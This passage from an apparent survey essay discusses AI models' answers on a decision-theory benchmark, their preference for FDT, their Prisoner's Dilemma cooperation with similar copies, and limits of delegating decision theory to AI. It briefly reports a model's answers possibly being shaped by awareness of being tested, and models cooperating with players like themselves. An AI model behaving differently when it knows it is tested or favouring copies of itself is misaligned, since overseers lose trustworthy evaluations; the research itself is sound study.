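By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could answer 98% of the 407 questions correctly, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 research had found that more capable models agree with EDT more often on the attitude questions, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 confirms this for the company's recent models. Both capability and agreement with EDT also rise when a model uses more computation to answer.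 The benchmark team later found that the correlation between capability and agreement with EDT was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's.

"Agreement with EDT" may be the wrong description, since EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all of these questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in ten. Other tests also suggest that models favour FDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which theory is correct. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that models from early 2026 take one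 box and smoke, the combination FDT recommends.

The models that understand the theories best tend to prefer FDT. This is weak evidence for the theory, though its supporters might see it as independent support, because the models have probably read a great deal of LessWrong. In a partial transcript published by Anthropic, Mythos 5 recognises the Evidential Blackmail problem from the FDT paper, recalls that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend refusing to pay, and notes that "No" is the expected answer. Anthropic adds that awareness of being tested may have influenced the model.

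The answers also change for reasons other than new arguments. Kimi's answers changed after it earned points for defecting. Another experimenter found that Fable takes both boxes when asked normally, and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

The attitude questions are also an imperfect measure. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will behave more like a follower of CDT than of EDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily give it. One member of the team identified 16 such questions among those where Claude Opus 4.7 didn't always give the EDT answer. That left 17 others, and FDT agrees with EDT on 13 of them. So a preference for FDT can't explain most of that model's departures from EDT.

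*Opus 4.7 Part 1* offers outsiders a bounty of $256, or twice that to charity, for labelling the questions with FDT's answers to a similar standard. The task is narrow and needs no credentials. But the team expects trouble finding cases where everyone would agree that FDT differs from an updateless version of EDT. Without an account of logical counterfactuals, what FDT recommends in such cases is often a matter of opinion.

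One can also test how models play against something like themselves. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven trials out of ten, and never above that level.

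Some models responded to the score regardless of its source. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two mostly ignored it, and even those two sometimes cooperated when it was 100%.

Kundu and colleagues also offer a theory of what a player should expect from a similar opponent. If the player changes its move, the opponent makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps its original move. With the payoffs from the FairBot example, suppose both are defecting and getting 1 each. Switching to cooperation yields 2 if the opponent switches too and 0 if not, an average of 2b, so switching is better if b is above 0.5. EDT recommends cooperating in the same game only if the players' moves match with a probability above 0.75. A similarity of 60% could therefore favour either move, depending on whether it refers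 to b or to the probability that the moves match.

Kundu and colleagues present their theory as a description of how models behave. They doubt they will settle whether ideal agents should reason this way, since a defender of CDT would still defect.

### Narrow questions and their limits

In most of these cases, progress that both sides could recognise came from a narrower question with its own test. The questions were which programs are unexploitable (Bárász and colleagues), where learners settle (Bell and colleagues) and what a theory recommends (the benchmark). This is partly to be expected, because opponents are most likely to accept results that anyone can check. UDT became influential without such a test, though mostly among people who like its verdicts.

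The answers have had only a limited effect on the original question. The money-extraction argument had the most effect, because it relied on a standard that defenders of CDT already cared about. An outsider who wants to persuade both sides could look for more standards of that kind. She would still need some expertise, because a defender can reply, as Schwarz did, that the argument targets the wrong version of the theory.

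### Can AI systems take over the problem?

AI systems now prove conjectures that have been open for decades, if someone has stated them precisely. This makes narrow questions much easier to answer. A newcomer in 2014 would have needed to know a lot of logic to prove something like the FairBot theorem, but today she could ask a model to attempt the proof and have a computer check the result. Kundu and colleagues have already worked in a similar way in this area, developing many of their theoretical results with help from a language model and then verifying the proofs themselves. This was possible because they had defined what they meant by similarity and by equilibrium.

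"Identify the best action" isn't a precise conjecture of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein expected AI systems to take over much scientific work, and they chose problems for the agenda that they thought people couldn't safely hand over. They warned against delegating a crucial task to a machine before people have worked out, in theory, precisely what the task is. Probability theory, for example, lets people ask a machine for better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning. Without the theory, they could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", which is much harder to delegate because nobody could say exactly what the machine should produce.

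The warning applies well to decision theory today. A model could prove that an algorithm meets a given criterion, or that two criteria conflict. If asked to choose the criterion, it might well return FDT, and users would have to work out whether it had found a good argument or repeated its training data. Kimi's changed answer shows how easily training can affect a model's output.

One could instead try to make models better at the kind of argument that leads to a criterion. Cooper and Oesterheld's team is working towards this. They point out that training depends on reliable feedback, which is scarce for questions that experiment or proof can't settle. Their main test contains 1,461 arguments against positions in decision theory, philosophy and AI risk, and it measures how closely a model's ratings of the arguments match those of human experts. People can judge an argument against a position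 without knowing whether the position is true.

On the full index, which combines this test with DTBench and a test of consistency, the best model in August 2026 scored 73.6, and the team puts the practical maximum at about 91. But Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with Cooper. For a subset of about 50 arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings before discussing them. The experts agreed with one another more than the models agreed with the experts, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than one person's taste. Still, a model's score depends on the judgement of a few insiders, just as a newcomer might worry that her own success does.

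Some researchers would rather work out how to make AI systems good at philosophy in general, and let them find and repair flaws in their own decision theories. They compare this to factoring a large number, where it is easier to look for an algorithm than to find the factors by hand. But anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors, and there is no such check for a proposed decision theory.
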